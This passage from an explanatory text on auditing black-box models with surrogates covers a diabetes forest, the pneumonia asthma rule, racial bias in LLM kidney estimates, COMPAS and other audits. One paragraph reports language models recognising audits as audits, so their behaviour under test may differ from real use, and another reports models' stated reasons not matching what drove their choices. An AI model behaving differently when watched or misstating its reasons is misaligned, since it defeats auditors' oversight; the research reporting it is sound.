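The branch covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Age and high cholesterol are both known risk factors for diabetes, but the tree labelled these patients low-risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, and high-risk otherwise. The contrast is easy to read from the tree because only those diagnoses separate the high-risk patients in this branch from the low-risk ones.

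Bastani and colleagues interviewed a physician, who knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes. After looking at the tree, the physician suggested that the diagnoses were signs that a patient had seen a doctor. A patient whose records mention a nail infection has probably seen a doctor in the past year, and the doctor may also have recommended ways to prevent diabetes. A patient with no such diagnosis may not have seen a doctor and may not know about the risk.

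Bastani and colleagues checked this explanation against the number of visits. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with a single visit. Without that explanation, one would expect the reverse, since people who go to the doctor tend to be sicker. The pattern was statistically significant in both the forest and the patient data, so the tree had not introduced it.

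Suppose a clinic used the forest to decide who should get dietary advice and regular blood tests. A 58-year-old with high cholesterol and a nail infection would get a low-risk label and lose this care, even though the care may be why their risk was low. The forest's predictions for such patients could be accurate only while their care continues. Bastani and colleagues warn that many patients in this subgroup particularly need preventive care.

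### Why a feature ranking missed the pattern

A common way to summarise a random forest is to rank its features by relative influence, a score for how much each contributes to the predictions. None of the diagnoses in this branch was among the forest's top 40 features. The ranking covers all patients together, while the pattern appears only among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

A correlation across all patients can hide such a pattern. For example, the correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was 0.008 across all patients but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. The invented numbers below have almost the same correlations.

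| Patients | High-risk, with abdominal pain | High-risk, without abdominal pain |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 with high cholesterol | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 9 of 100 (9%) | 56 of 700 (8%) |
| All patients | 19 of 150 (13%) | 101 of 850 (12%) |

Abdominal pain is associated with a lower risk in the first row and a slightly higher risk in the second. The two effects nearly cancel in the last row, so an analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that abdominal pain hardly matters.

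The analyst could look inside subgroups instead, but even if all 384 features were yes-or-no conditions, testing each one within the subgroup defined by each pair of the others would take about 28 million comparisons. The tree drew attention to one of these subgroups without anyone having to suspect it first.

A tree trained directly on the recorded diabetes diagnoses might have found the same pattern, since it was in the data, but Bastani and colleagues don't report such a comparison. That tree would have had few diabetes cases to train on, because about 48 of the 404 training patients would have had the disease. The surrogate could also be trained on invented patients, but the forest that labelled them was trained on the same 404 people, so they made the forest easier to describe without adding evidence about diabetes.

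### Weaknesses of the diabetes case

The forest was a poor classifier, with an F1 score of only 0.24 on the recorded diagnoses. About 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, so a "classifier" that labelled everyone high-risk would have a precision of 0.118, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of

$$\frac{2\times 0.118\times 1}{0.118+1}\approx 0.21.$$

By this measure, the forest was barely better than flagging everyone, so a hospital would have had good reason to reject it without seeing the tree.

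The data were also limited, since only about 68 of the 578 patients had diabetes and fewer still were also over 50 with high cholesterol. The pattern's significance in these data is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the forest had learned from most of the same patients and the tree had then isolated a striking subgroup. The visit counts are better evidence because the physician's explanation predicted the result before anyone checked it.

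Bastani and colleagues also trained a forest on 402 patients from a second healthcare provider and found a similar branch in its tree, this time starting with chest pain. The two providers recorded diagnoses differently. At the first, 30% of patients had the code for unspecified high cholesterol and 2% had the code for a mixed form, while at the second the shares were 18% and 19%. Since a similar pattern appeared despite these differences, it is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

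The specific diagnoses in the tree are probably less reliable than the general pattern. Trees extracted from the same forest differ from run to run, so another run might have replaced the nail infection with a different minor complaint. If the physician was right, that complaint would have pointed to the same explanation, because any minor diagnosis is a sign of a visit.

That explanation rests on one physician's judgement, and the visit counts do not rule out other explanations. People with no earlier visits may have entered the records because symptoms of diabetes led them to see a doctor. They would then have a high rate of diabetes even if medical advice had prevented no cases. The pattern would still be a poor reason to give anyone less care, but we could not conclude from it that care had lowered the risk.

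Among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the forest also predicted higher risk for the younger ones, although younger people normally have a lower risk. Bastani and colleagues suggest that high cholesterol may be a stronger warning sign at a young age, which would make the pattern medically sound. Alternatively, doctors may be more likely to urge older patients to take preventive measures, which would make the pattern confounded. Bastani and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct.

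### Which models showed the asthma pattern

The better-known example of a confounded pattern in medicine comes from the 1990s pneumonia project mentioned earlier, which aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained a program on the records of 9,847 hospital patients to learn if-then rules that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. Asthma was one of the inputs.

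Caruana and colleagues reported 20 years after the paper that, on one of the project's datasets, the program had learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This rule, which later became famous, does not appear in the paper. Doctors on the project, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, concluded that the pattern was real but reflected treatment, since patients with asthma usually went straight to hospital and often into intensive care. In the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) added that these patients probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

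All four models in the table learned from recorded deaths, so none of them was a surrogate. The published accounts don't describe anyone finding the asthma rule by looking inside a neural network, though people sometimes tell the story that way.

| Model | How the asthma pattern came to light |
|---|---|
| Rule learner, 1990s | It appeared as a readable rule |
| Logistic regression, 1990s | Asthma had a negative weight |
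| Neural network, 1990s | Researchers inferred that the network had learned it |
| Additive model with pairs of features, 2015 | The asthma term lowered the predicted risk |

The evidence that the neural network learned the pattern is indirect. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it had "certainly" done so if the rule learner had. Caruana used "probably" in his 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. The inference is plausible because the network was more accurate than the rules and learned from the same records. A direct check would have been to run the network twice on each patient's record, with and without asthma, and compare the predictions.

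The case is therefore stronger evidence for readable models trained on outcomes than for surrogates. The project team chose logistic regression over the network, and a doctor could correct the regression's asthma weight by setting it to zero or making it positive. Editing a surrogate would have left the network unchanged. Caruana and colleagues mention several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but the team rejected the network because nobody knew what else might need repair.

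The data, at least, justified that worry. The additive model of 2015 also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, and Caruana later reported the same for heart disease. According to Caruana, the 1990s rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. A readable model trained on outcomes can miss patterns that a black box trained on the same records has learned. A surrogate of the network would have described the network itself and might have revealed such patterns, but the pneumonia project did not test this use.

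But finding a single-feature pattern such as asthma does not require a surrogate either. An analyst could change each of the 46 features in turn and ask a doctor about any surprising effects. The diabetes case is better evidence for surrogates in this respect, because its pattern depended on age and cholesterol as well as the extra diagnoses.

The additive model also had oddities that were not treatment effects. It assigned a lower risk to 105-year-olds than to 95-year-olds, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to overfitting, since the data included very few people that old. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because the records listed a rate of zero for 91% of patients and contained no values between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals had coded every normal rate as zero. Doctors who read such curves have to separate dangerous patterns from harmless quirks of the data, and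 they cannot do this from the curves alone.

### How a confounded pattern passes an accuracy test

The pneumonia models passed the project's tests. Its clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. One set of rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died, just under 1%. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the same data, including the rules and a neural network. When each model selected the same share of patients as likely survivors, the death rates among those patients were within one percentage point of each other.

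These tests could not expose the asthma pattern because all the test patients had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated that using the models for admission decisions required assuming that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption may not hold for asthma patients.

A scoring rule can even penalise a model for being safer. Suppose 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. If a model predicts probability $p$ for a group whose recorded death rate is $q$, its average squared error is

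$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

On hospital records, $q$ is 0.06, so a model that predicts 6% has an error of 0.056 and one that predicts 20% has an error of 0.076. The first model scores better on the test, but the second model's prediction would be the right one for deciding whether to send these patients home. If the hospital relied on the first model and sent 1,000 of them home, 200 would die instead of 60.

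In the comparison by Caruana and colleagues, the additive model with pairs of features had the highest AUC on the pneumonia data, 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, even though it contained the asthma, chest pain and lung disease patterns. The comparison does not measure how much these patterns contributed to the score.

Better data would help, but some of it would be unethical to collect. Cooper and colleagues note that randomly sending patients home in a trial would expose some of the severely ill to harm. Later in the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records that included people treated at home, and predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Including these outcomes might weaken the asthma pattern, because a patient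 who survived respiratory failure thanks to intensive care would count as a bad outcome instead of a good one. It would not remove the effect of earlier or better treatment that prevented respiratory failure.

### Race and kidney function in language models

A more recent clinical study, *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), did find a named group that black-box models treated wrongly. The researchers fitted surrogates to three older language models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one experiment, they asked each model to estimate how well the kidneys of 20,000 invented patients filtered blood. The prompts gave each patient's age, sex, race and blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

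The surrogate had the form of the standard medical equation:

$$\text{eGFR}=\mu\,\min\!\Big(\frac{c}{\alpha},1\Big)^{\beta_1}\max\!\Big(\frac{c}{\alpha},1\Big)^{\beta_2}\gamma^{\text{age}}\,\delta^{\text{female}}\,\varepsilon^{\text{Black}}.$$

Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, $c$ is the creatinine level, and $\alpha$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponents "female" and "Black" are 1 if the description applies to the patient and 0 otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a linear model, so ordinary regression can estimate the remaining constants. The relevant constant is $\varepsilon$, the factor by which the estimate for a Black patient differs from that for a White patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level.

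A 2009 version of the medical equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, but doctors have since rejected the racial adjustment. The surrogates gave factors of 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. With Claude's factor, an estimate of 50 for a White patient becomes 61 for an otherwise identical Black patient. Han and colleagues point out that such overestimates can hide kidney disease and delay treatment.

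Rudin's objection that a surrogate may use race when the original model does not has little force here. Han and colleagues drew each patient's race independently of age, sex and creatinine, and the prompts contained nothing else about the patient. This is close to a randomised experiment, so a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the language model's response to race.

For the same reason, a surrogate was not essential. Comparing the average logarithm of the answers for Black and White patients would have given nearly the same factor, though with more noise. The researchers were also looking for this fault, since earlier work had found language models recommending race-based equations. The surrogate therefore measured the strength of a suspected bias, unlike the diabetes tree, which pointed to a subgroup that nobody had suspected.

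Han and colleagues' experiment on heart disease is less convincing. They asked each model for the ten-year risk of 20,000 invented patients, ten times per patient, and fitted a linear surrogate with 20 risk factors. Gemini's surrogate had a negative coefficient for uric acid (−0.046, 95% interval −0.071 to −0.021), although high uric acid is associated with higher risk in medical studies. But Han and colleagues had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten answers about one patient may contain little more information than one. If the ten answers were identical and the regression treated them as independent, the interval should be about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as wide. It would then run from about −0.125 to 0.033 and include zero.

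Han and colleagues tested Gemini's surrogate and a standard American risk calculator on 357,113 people in Britain. The surrogate predicted heart attacks and strokes slightly better despite its reversed coefficient, which again shows that a model can predict well on real patients and still contain a medically doubtful pattern.

The surrogates also hid a fault in the language models, whose direct estimates of kidney function clustered around particular values. The surrogates' estimates formed a smooth range, which Han and colleagues count as an advantage of using the surrogate for predictions. For an analyst checking the language model, it is a disadvantage, because the surrogate does not reproduce a defect that patients would be exposed to.

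A reassuring coefficient can also mislead. Gemini's race factor of 1.008 describes an average over all the invented patients, so overestimates for some Black patients could cancel underestimates for others. Han and colleagues warn that finding no bias does not prove there is none, since the analyst may have chosen the wrong inputs or too simple a model.

### Unplanted subgroups in the stroke models

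The 2026 stroke study by Liu and Yang did check reported subgroups on the original models. Besides recovering the planted flaws, the language model Astra could report any other group of patients whose predicted risk seemed out of line. Over all its query-only audits, it reported 55 subgroups, and 34 passed the check. At least 24 of these were planted, one for each run on a model with a mistreated subgroup, so at most ten were not. Another 18 reports described something the checking program did not find in the model at all.

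Even the confirmed reports may not be errors. A report was confirmed only if the subgroup's predicted risk differed by at least 0.25 in log-odds from the sum of single-feature effects. Such a difference can be correct, for example when two symptoms are more dangerous together than their separate effects suggest. Confirming an error would require comparing the predictions with the subgroup's actual outcomes, and confirming a confounded pattern would also require knowing how doctors had treated the patients.

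The order in which Astra's reports listed problems was not much help either when a model had no planted flaw. Astra listed problems in 21 runs on such models. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of those runs, and in 11 the program found no trace of it.

Liu and Yang did use patient outcomes to test the unexpected relationships that Astra had drawn from these models. They discarded those that did not hold in the training data and tested the rest on patients who had joined the trial later, where 33% held. An ordinary regression search of the outcome records, which did not use the black boxes, did about as well, with 30%. Astra had 19 distinct relationships that held, and the regression search also found 16 of them.

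## Audits of criminal-justice and credit scores

Bastani and colleagues trained the diabetes forest themselves, and Han and colleagues could query the language models as often as they liked. An outside auditor of a commercial risk score usually has only a table listing each person's score, what happened to that person afterwards, and some of the facts the score may depend on. *Access Denied* (2025), which classifies outside audits by what the auditor can see, counts this as black-box access because the auditor observes a sample of inputs and outputs but not the system itself.

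An auditor who has only a table of data can't change one fact about a person and see whether the score changes. A surrogate can still show where the scores differ from the outcomes, but checking why is much harder.

### COMPAS scores and re-arrests

The most disputed example is COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Courts across the United States use it, but the company Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps its formula as a trade secret. In 2016 journalists at the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the defendants had been arrested in 2013 or 2014, and ProPublica collected records of their later arrests through March 2016.

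Tan and colleagues fitted a mimic model to these scores and an outcome model to the re-arrests, as they had done for two policing scores with published inputs. The two models showed similar effects for earlier offences over most of the range, and for age between 20 and 70. The table lists where the models differed and the reasons Tan and colleagues suggest.

| Group | Mimic compared with outcome model | Suggested reasons |
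|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 and 19 | Low risk in the mimic, highest risk in the outcome model | Few people this young in the data; COMPAS may not model interactions well |
| Over 70 | The curves differ | Very few people this old; COMPAS may be deliberately simple at extreme ages |
| Race | Higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White ones | The recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination |
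| Gender | Higher risk for women and lower risk for men | Few women in the data |

Any of these gaps could also involve features that COMPAS uses and the table lacks.

Scarce data explain the gap for people over 70 better than the gap for women. The dataset covers fewer than 7,000 people. At most about 35 of them (0.5%) are over 70, too few to support firm conclusions about either curve. Up to about 1,300 (19%) are women, which should be enough to estimate an average difference between women and men.

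The explanation from interactions seems weaker. Tan and colleagues found that being very young interacted strongly with gender, charge severity and length of stay. They suggest that if COMPAS cannot represent such interactions, it may have to give all very young people low scores. But an additive model fitted to the same records can still match the average re-arrest rate at each age. The explanation would work only if COMPAS was fitted to data on different people or uses a cruder age term.

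Bias in the recorded outcomes would probably make the racial gap more serious. The records count arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, they overstate re-offending among Black defendants. The outcome model's curve for race would then be too high for Black defendants, and the mimic's curve is even higher.

### Testing for missing features

None of the models that Tan and colleagues trained to mimic COMPAS copied it closely. They tried a linear model, additive models with and without interactions between pairs of features, and a random forest, all of which had typical errors of 2.0 to 2.1 points. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 2.9, so the models would explain only about half of the variation in the scores.

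More training data would not have made the mimic much more accurate. About 3,000 other people had scores but no recorded outcomes, and adding them to the training data lowered the mimic's error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Training on just 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1. Tan and colleagues therefore suspected that COMPAS used features missing from the table, and their missing-feature test, described earlier, supported this.

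If COMPAS uses information that also predicts re-arrest, such as drug problems, and the table lacks it, the mimic and the outcome model should make large errors on the same people. If $S$ is the score, $O$ the outcome (1 for a re-arrest, 0 otherwise), and $\hat S$ and $\hat O$ the two models' predictions, the test asks whether

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(|\hat S-S|,\;|\hat O-O|\big)>0.$$

The 95% interval for this correlation ran from 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and did not go above 0.03 for any of the other three scores that Tan and colleagues audited.

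The correlation for COMPAS is small, and it could have another cause. A predicted probability of 50% is always off by 0.5, because the outcome is either 0 or 1, while a correct prediction of 10% is off by only 0.18 on average. Errors in predicting re-arrest are therefore largest for people at medium risk. Errors in copying the score may also be largest for them, because scores cannot go below 1 or above 10. The two kinds of error could then be correlated even if the missing features had nothing to do with re-arrest.

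Evidence besides the test also points to missing features. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) compared the available records with the questionnaire items listed in the COMPAS documentation. Even with probation data from the county added, the records covered all four items on criminal involvement and eight of the nine on violence, but none of the 12 on work and education or the ten on substance abuse.

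### What a gap means when features are missing

Missing features make it hard to say what COMPAS does with race or age, but they do not make every gap meaningless. Let $x$ stand for the features in the auditor's table and $z$ for the missing ones. If the score, converted to a probability, were correct given all of its inputs, then its average among people with the same $x$ would be

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid x]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(O=1\mid x,z)\,\big|\,x\big]=\Pr(O=1\mid x).$$

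The outcome model estimates the right-hand side, so the two models would agree apart from sampling noise, no matter how many features the auditor lacked. This holds only approximately for Tan and colleagues' curves, which are in log-odds. Still, a clear gap between the models suggests that the scores are too high or too low for a group, judged by the recorded outcomes.

The gap does not identify the feature at fault. Suppose unemployment, which the auditor cannot see, raises the chance of re-arrest by 20 percentage points. Half the defendants in one racial group are unemployed, against a fifth in another. If the black box adds the correct 20 points for unemployment, both models show the first group 6 points higher, and there is no gap. If it adds 40 points, the mimic shows a difference of 12 points and the outcome model still shows 6, so the auditor sees a racial gap caused by the wrong weight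 on unemployment.

### ProPublica's surrogate and its critics

ProPublica had already published a well-known analysis of the same data, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which measured the score's accuracy and tested it for bias. It found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to re-offend more often than White ones. The journalists also fitted a simple surrogate of COMPAS, a logistic regression that predicted the score from race, age, criminal history and sex. They concluded from its large coefficient for race that being Black raised a defendant's score even when the other features were the same.

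Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp soon replied, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. Rudin and colleagues later objected more specifically to the regression, which sorted ages into three broad bins and gave everyone in a bin the same age adjustment. Since race and age are correlated in these data, a coefficient for race could reflect age differences within the bins, whether or not COMPAS uses race.

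Rudin and colleagues got this detail wrong themselves at first. The 2018 version of their paper, by Rudin, Wang and Coker under the same title, criticised ProPublica for assuming that the score changed linearly with age. The 2020 version correctly describes the three age bins. Both sides had misdescribed a model, but only the mistake about ProPublica's model could be corrected by reading the model, because ProPublica had published its code and data.

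The objection to the regression does not affect the comparison of error rates, which requires only scores and outcomes. In their 2018 version, Rudin and colleagues argued that if the regression is invalid, the comparison is too. They reasoned that ProPublica, by controlling for age and criminal history, had accepted that a score based on those two features alone would be fair. This argument disputes what unequal error rates mean, but not that they exist. Their stronger point is that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so unequal error rates cannot show that a score uses race.

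### Reconstructing the age term

Rudin and colleagues also criticise Tan and colleagues' additive mimic. They think its form is probably right, but that it cannot show how COMPAS uses age because so many of COMPAS's inputs are missing. If older people differ from younger ones in their answers to the missing questions, the effect of those answers will appear in the mimic as an effect of age.

Their own method is meant to avoid this by looking only at people whose scores should depend on age alone. According to the COMPAS documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. Someone with no criminal history, whose first arrest was the current one, should therefore have one of the lowest possible scores for their age. On a plot of raw scores against age, these people form the lower edge of the points, and that edge shows the age term.

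In the Broward County data this edge bends, whereas it would be a straight line if the documentation were literally correct. The raw general score falls by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 per year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. The score for violent crime bends more sharply, falling by 0.205 per year up to about age 22 and by 0.070 per year from there to about 35.

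This reconstruction also assumes that, at most ages, at least one person has the lowest possible value on every other part of the score. Rudin and colleagues could not check this for work, education or substance abuse. They fitted each curve to about 100 people. But the method has an advantage over an ordinary surrogate because it can recover the age term even when features are missing, if its assumptions hold.

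The two approaches give opposite impressions of how COMPAS treats teenagers. In Tan and colleagues' mimic, being 18 or 19 goes with low risk, while in the reconstruction the age term is highest for the youngest defendants. Both could be right, since teenagers might get the most points for age but few for the missing items, such as substance abuse, leaving their total scores low. Someone who read the mimic as a description of the formula would then try to correct the age term in the wrong direction, although the scores may be too low for this group.

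Northpointe's reply is the closest to a confirmation from anyone with access to the model. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes the company as calling the published equation an informal description and saying that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that COMPAS may well transform age nonlinearly, but the company did not confirm the particular curve they had drawn.

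The reply also exposed a weakness in the reconstruction. Rudin and colleagues had concluded that COMPAS depended only weakly on criminal history, but they had counted charges, while Northpointe said the score counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern. Critics often described COMPAS as using 137 inputs from its questionnaire, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of these are "needs factors" that do not enter the risk score. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 inputs.

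### Whether COMPAS depends on race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the raw scores, then tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. The table lists the typical errors for the general score.

| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

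For each model that used race, Rudin and colleagues found an almost equally accurate one without it, so they hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

But a small change in average error can accompany a noticeable difference between groups. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of Black and White defendants, race is unrelated to the other features, and the scores of the two groups differ by a constant $\delta$. Leaving out race then adds $\delta^2/4$ to the squared error. For the boosted trees,

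$$\frac{\delta^2}{4}=0.521^2-0.506^2\approx 0.0154,\qquad \delta\approx 0.25.$$

On the reconstructed age curve, a difference of 0.25 points corresponds to an age gap of more than four years between two defendants under 33. The other three methods give 0.20 to 0.22 points. Race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the difference would have to be larger to have the same effect on the error. Some of the improvement may be noise, but it appears with all four methods.

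A difference of this size still would not show that COMPAS uses race, because answers about work and education could produce it. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019) trained boosted trees to predict which defendants COMPAS scored as low-risk, then measured how much race contributed to the trees' predictions. The average contribution was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random. Race therefore helps to predict the scores from ProPublica's limited set of features, but it may be a proxy for features missing from that set.

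ProPublica's critics are therefore right that the regression does not reveal how COMPAS works, but ProPublica has a reasonable case that the scores differ by race among people who look alike in the records. Tan and colleagues' comparison also shows that the difference is larger than recorded re-arrests would justify. The data may not support more detailed conclusions. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise researchers for using this dataset as a benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

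Rudin and colleagues found the most striking individual errors without a surrogate, by comparing scores with criminal records. Some people with long histories had very low scores. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had a score of 1 for violence, the lowest possible. Since only the two age variables should be able to lower a score, the researchers suspect that someone entered the wrong data or left some out. Northpointe says that agencies using COMPAS have full access to its variables and scoring, so an agency could presumably check the data, but defendants learn only that the calculation is proprietary.

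### Mortgages during the housing crisis

Credit scores pose the same problem for an outside auditor, but the data from Lending Club, an online lender, seem more complete. Tan and colleagues used loans issued between 2007 and 2011 whose terms had ended, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They found no sign in their test that important features were missing.

In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later loans. The effect reached about 0.2 in log-odds, a 22% increase in the odds of default. The effect was much smaller in the mimic of Lending Club's scores. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its model cautiously, with a delay, as economic conditions changed.

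The gap was visible only because both models included a joint surface for home ownership and year of issue. Separate curves would have averaged the mortgage effect over all five years. However, the outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had scored the loans, so even a company that updated its model every day could not have known about them. The finding shows that the scores underestimated a risk, but it is weak evidence that slow updating was the cause. Tan and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to Lending Club's model.

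### Amazon's product ranking

A recent audit of a deployed system shows how much the choice of surrogate can matter. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated an investigation of Amazon's product ranking by the news organisation The Markup. Neither team could query the ranking system, so both trained models on listings collected from the website. These models were too complex to read directly, and Rawal and colleagues explained them with feature-importance scores.

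The Markup's mimic, a random forest, predicted rankings with 69% accuracy. Its most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by product reviews. A second random forest with standard settings was also 69% accurate but ranked the features differently. Three logistic regressions were between 69% and 72% accurate. Amazon could therefore dispute any finding from one mimic by pointing to another that was just as accurate. An auditor who wanted a particular answer could also choose a mimic that supported it.

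Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative that they say needs no mimic. It fits one curve per feature to the system's outputs while repeatedly hiding random subsets of the features, so each curve shows how much its feature helps to predict the output when others are unknown. In this analysis, whether a product was one of Amazon's own brands was again the most important feature, but whether Amazon was the seller also mattered, which the earlier analysis had missed. Rawal and colleagues see this as a possible sign that Amazon favours products it sells.

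Their method is still a surrogate in the sense used here, because it trains an additive model on another model's outputs. It avoids explaining one opaque copy with a second approximation, but its curves only show which features predict the ranking, and the ranking may not use those features. For example, products that Amazon sells might rank higher because they arrive sooner. Nobody with access to Amazon's system has confirmed either finding. In Liu and Yang's stroke audits, where a program could check reported problems on the models, 60% of the reported problems failed the check.

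Regulators may not have much more access than journalists. According to Rawal and colleagues, the EU's AI Act lets them see a system's outputs on fixed data but does not always let them obtain predictions for new cases.

### Language models that make decisions

Auditors of language models can usually query them, so they can test a surrogate's explanation directly. Rawal and colleagues set up a filter that used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to select résumés for IT jobs. Their surrogate gave negligible importance to race, gender and political orientation. This agreed with an earlier study that tested the same kind of filter by changing names and political orientation on otherwise identical résumés. Queries to the model therefore support the finding, but the finding is that a fault was absent, and the filter was a research replica rather than an employer's own system.

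An auditor who can make such queries may not need a surrogate to look for a suspected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect after correction for multiple tests. The order of the candidates had as large an effect as any demographic effect they measured, and the models nearly always identified a transparent audit as an audit. A surrogate trained on answers from such an audit might accurately describe how a model behaves under test but provide little information about how it treats real applicants.

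Surrogates are more useful for finding out which of several considerations drove a decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each described by four attributes. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices as a surrogate, and these regressions predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute a language model named as most important matched the regression's main driver only 61% of the time, so an auditor who relied on the models' stated reasons would often have reached a different conclusion from one who used the surrogates.

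Freedman and Toni checked the regression against the models by removing attributes or making them equal for both options, to test whether the attributes it ranked highly had more influence on the choices. Auditors of COMPAS or Amazon cannot run this kind of test. Access to a model's internal values can reveal still more. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) measures how strongly a language model favours approval over denial in mortgage decisions, so it can detect racial differences too small to change a decision.

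### Checking a surrogate against written records

Good records can sometimes substitute for querying the decision-maker. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted small decision trees to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The black boxes here were people, but the auditors faced a familiar limit. They had a table of 22,361 cases and could not ask for a decision on an invented defendant.

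For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues generated every small tree that fitted the decisions nearly as well as the best one, then looked for cases that all of these trees got wrong. These cases made up 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. This method avoids the problem with the Amazon mimics, because the cases it finds are the same whichever of these trees is chosen as the surrogate.

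The researchers then read the hearing records and arrest forms for a sample of these cases. Every one involved a mistake in the data, out-of-county charges missing from the table, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. In this sample, these faults and omissions in the table made the magistrate's judgement look erratic. A similar check on the unexplained COMPAS scores would require the completed questionnaires.

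## Searching the original model's errors directly

An analyst who has recorded outcomes can look for faults without building a surrogate. The analyst runs the original model on held-back cases, marks each case as right or wrong, and trains a readable model to predict the marks. If $b(x_i)$ is the black box's label for case $i$ and $y_i$ the recorded outcome, a surrogate learns to predict $b(x_i)$, while an error search learns to predict

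$$e_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b(x_i)\neq y_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both can produce a short tree, but the error search chooses its splits to separate wrong labels from right ones.

### An error tree by hand

Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tool that builds such a tree. The tool shows each node's number of cases, error rate and error coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in that node.

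Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's readmission classifier mislabels 1,240 of 10,000 held-back patients. The Gini impurity of the correct-or-mislabeled marks is $1-0.124^2-0.876^2$, or 0.217. A candidate split at age 70 lowers the impurity by only 0.003, since the classifier mislabels 700 of the 4,000 older patients and 540 of the 6,000 younger ones.

Another candidate is dialysis. The classifier labels all 300 dialysis patients low-risk, but 240 of them return. It mislabels 1,000 of the other 9,700 patients. The impurity after this split is

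$$0.03\,(1-0.8^2-0.2^2)+0.97\,(1-0.103^2-0.897^2)\approx 0.189,$$

a gain of 0.028. The tree therefore splits on dialysis first, although it applies to only 3% of patients. Suppose the next two splits are on living alone and on being over 80.

| Leaf | Patients | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 300 | 240 | 80% | 19% |
| Not on dialysis, lives alone, over 80 | 400 | 220 | 55% | 18% |
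| Not on dialysis, lives alone, 80 or younger | 1,100 | 140 | 13% | 11% |
| Not on dialysis, lives with others | 8,200 | 640 | 8% | 52% |

The first two leaves contain 7% of the patients and 37% of the errors, so the analyst would start there. The last leaf contains more errors than those two combined, but among many more patients. The tree doesn't show whether the errors are missed returns or false alarms, so the analyst also has to look at the classifier's labels.

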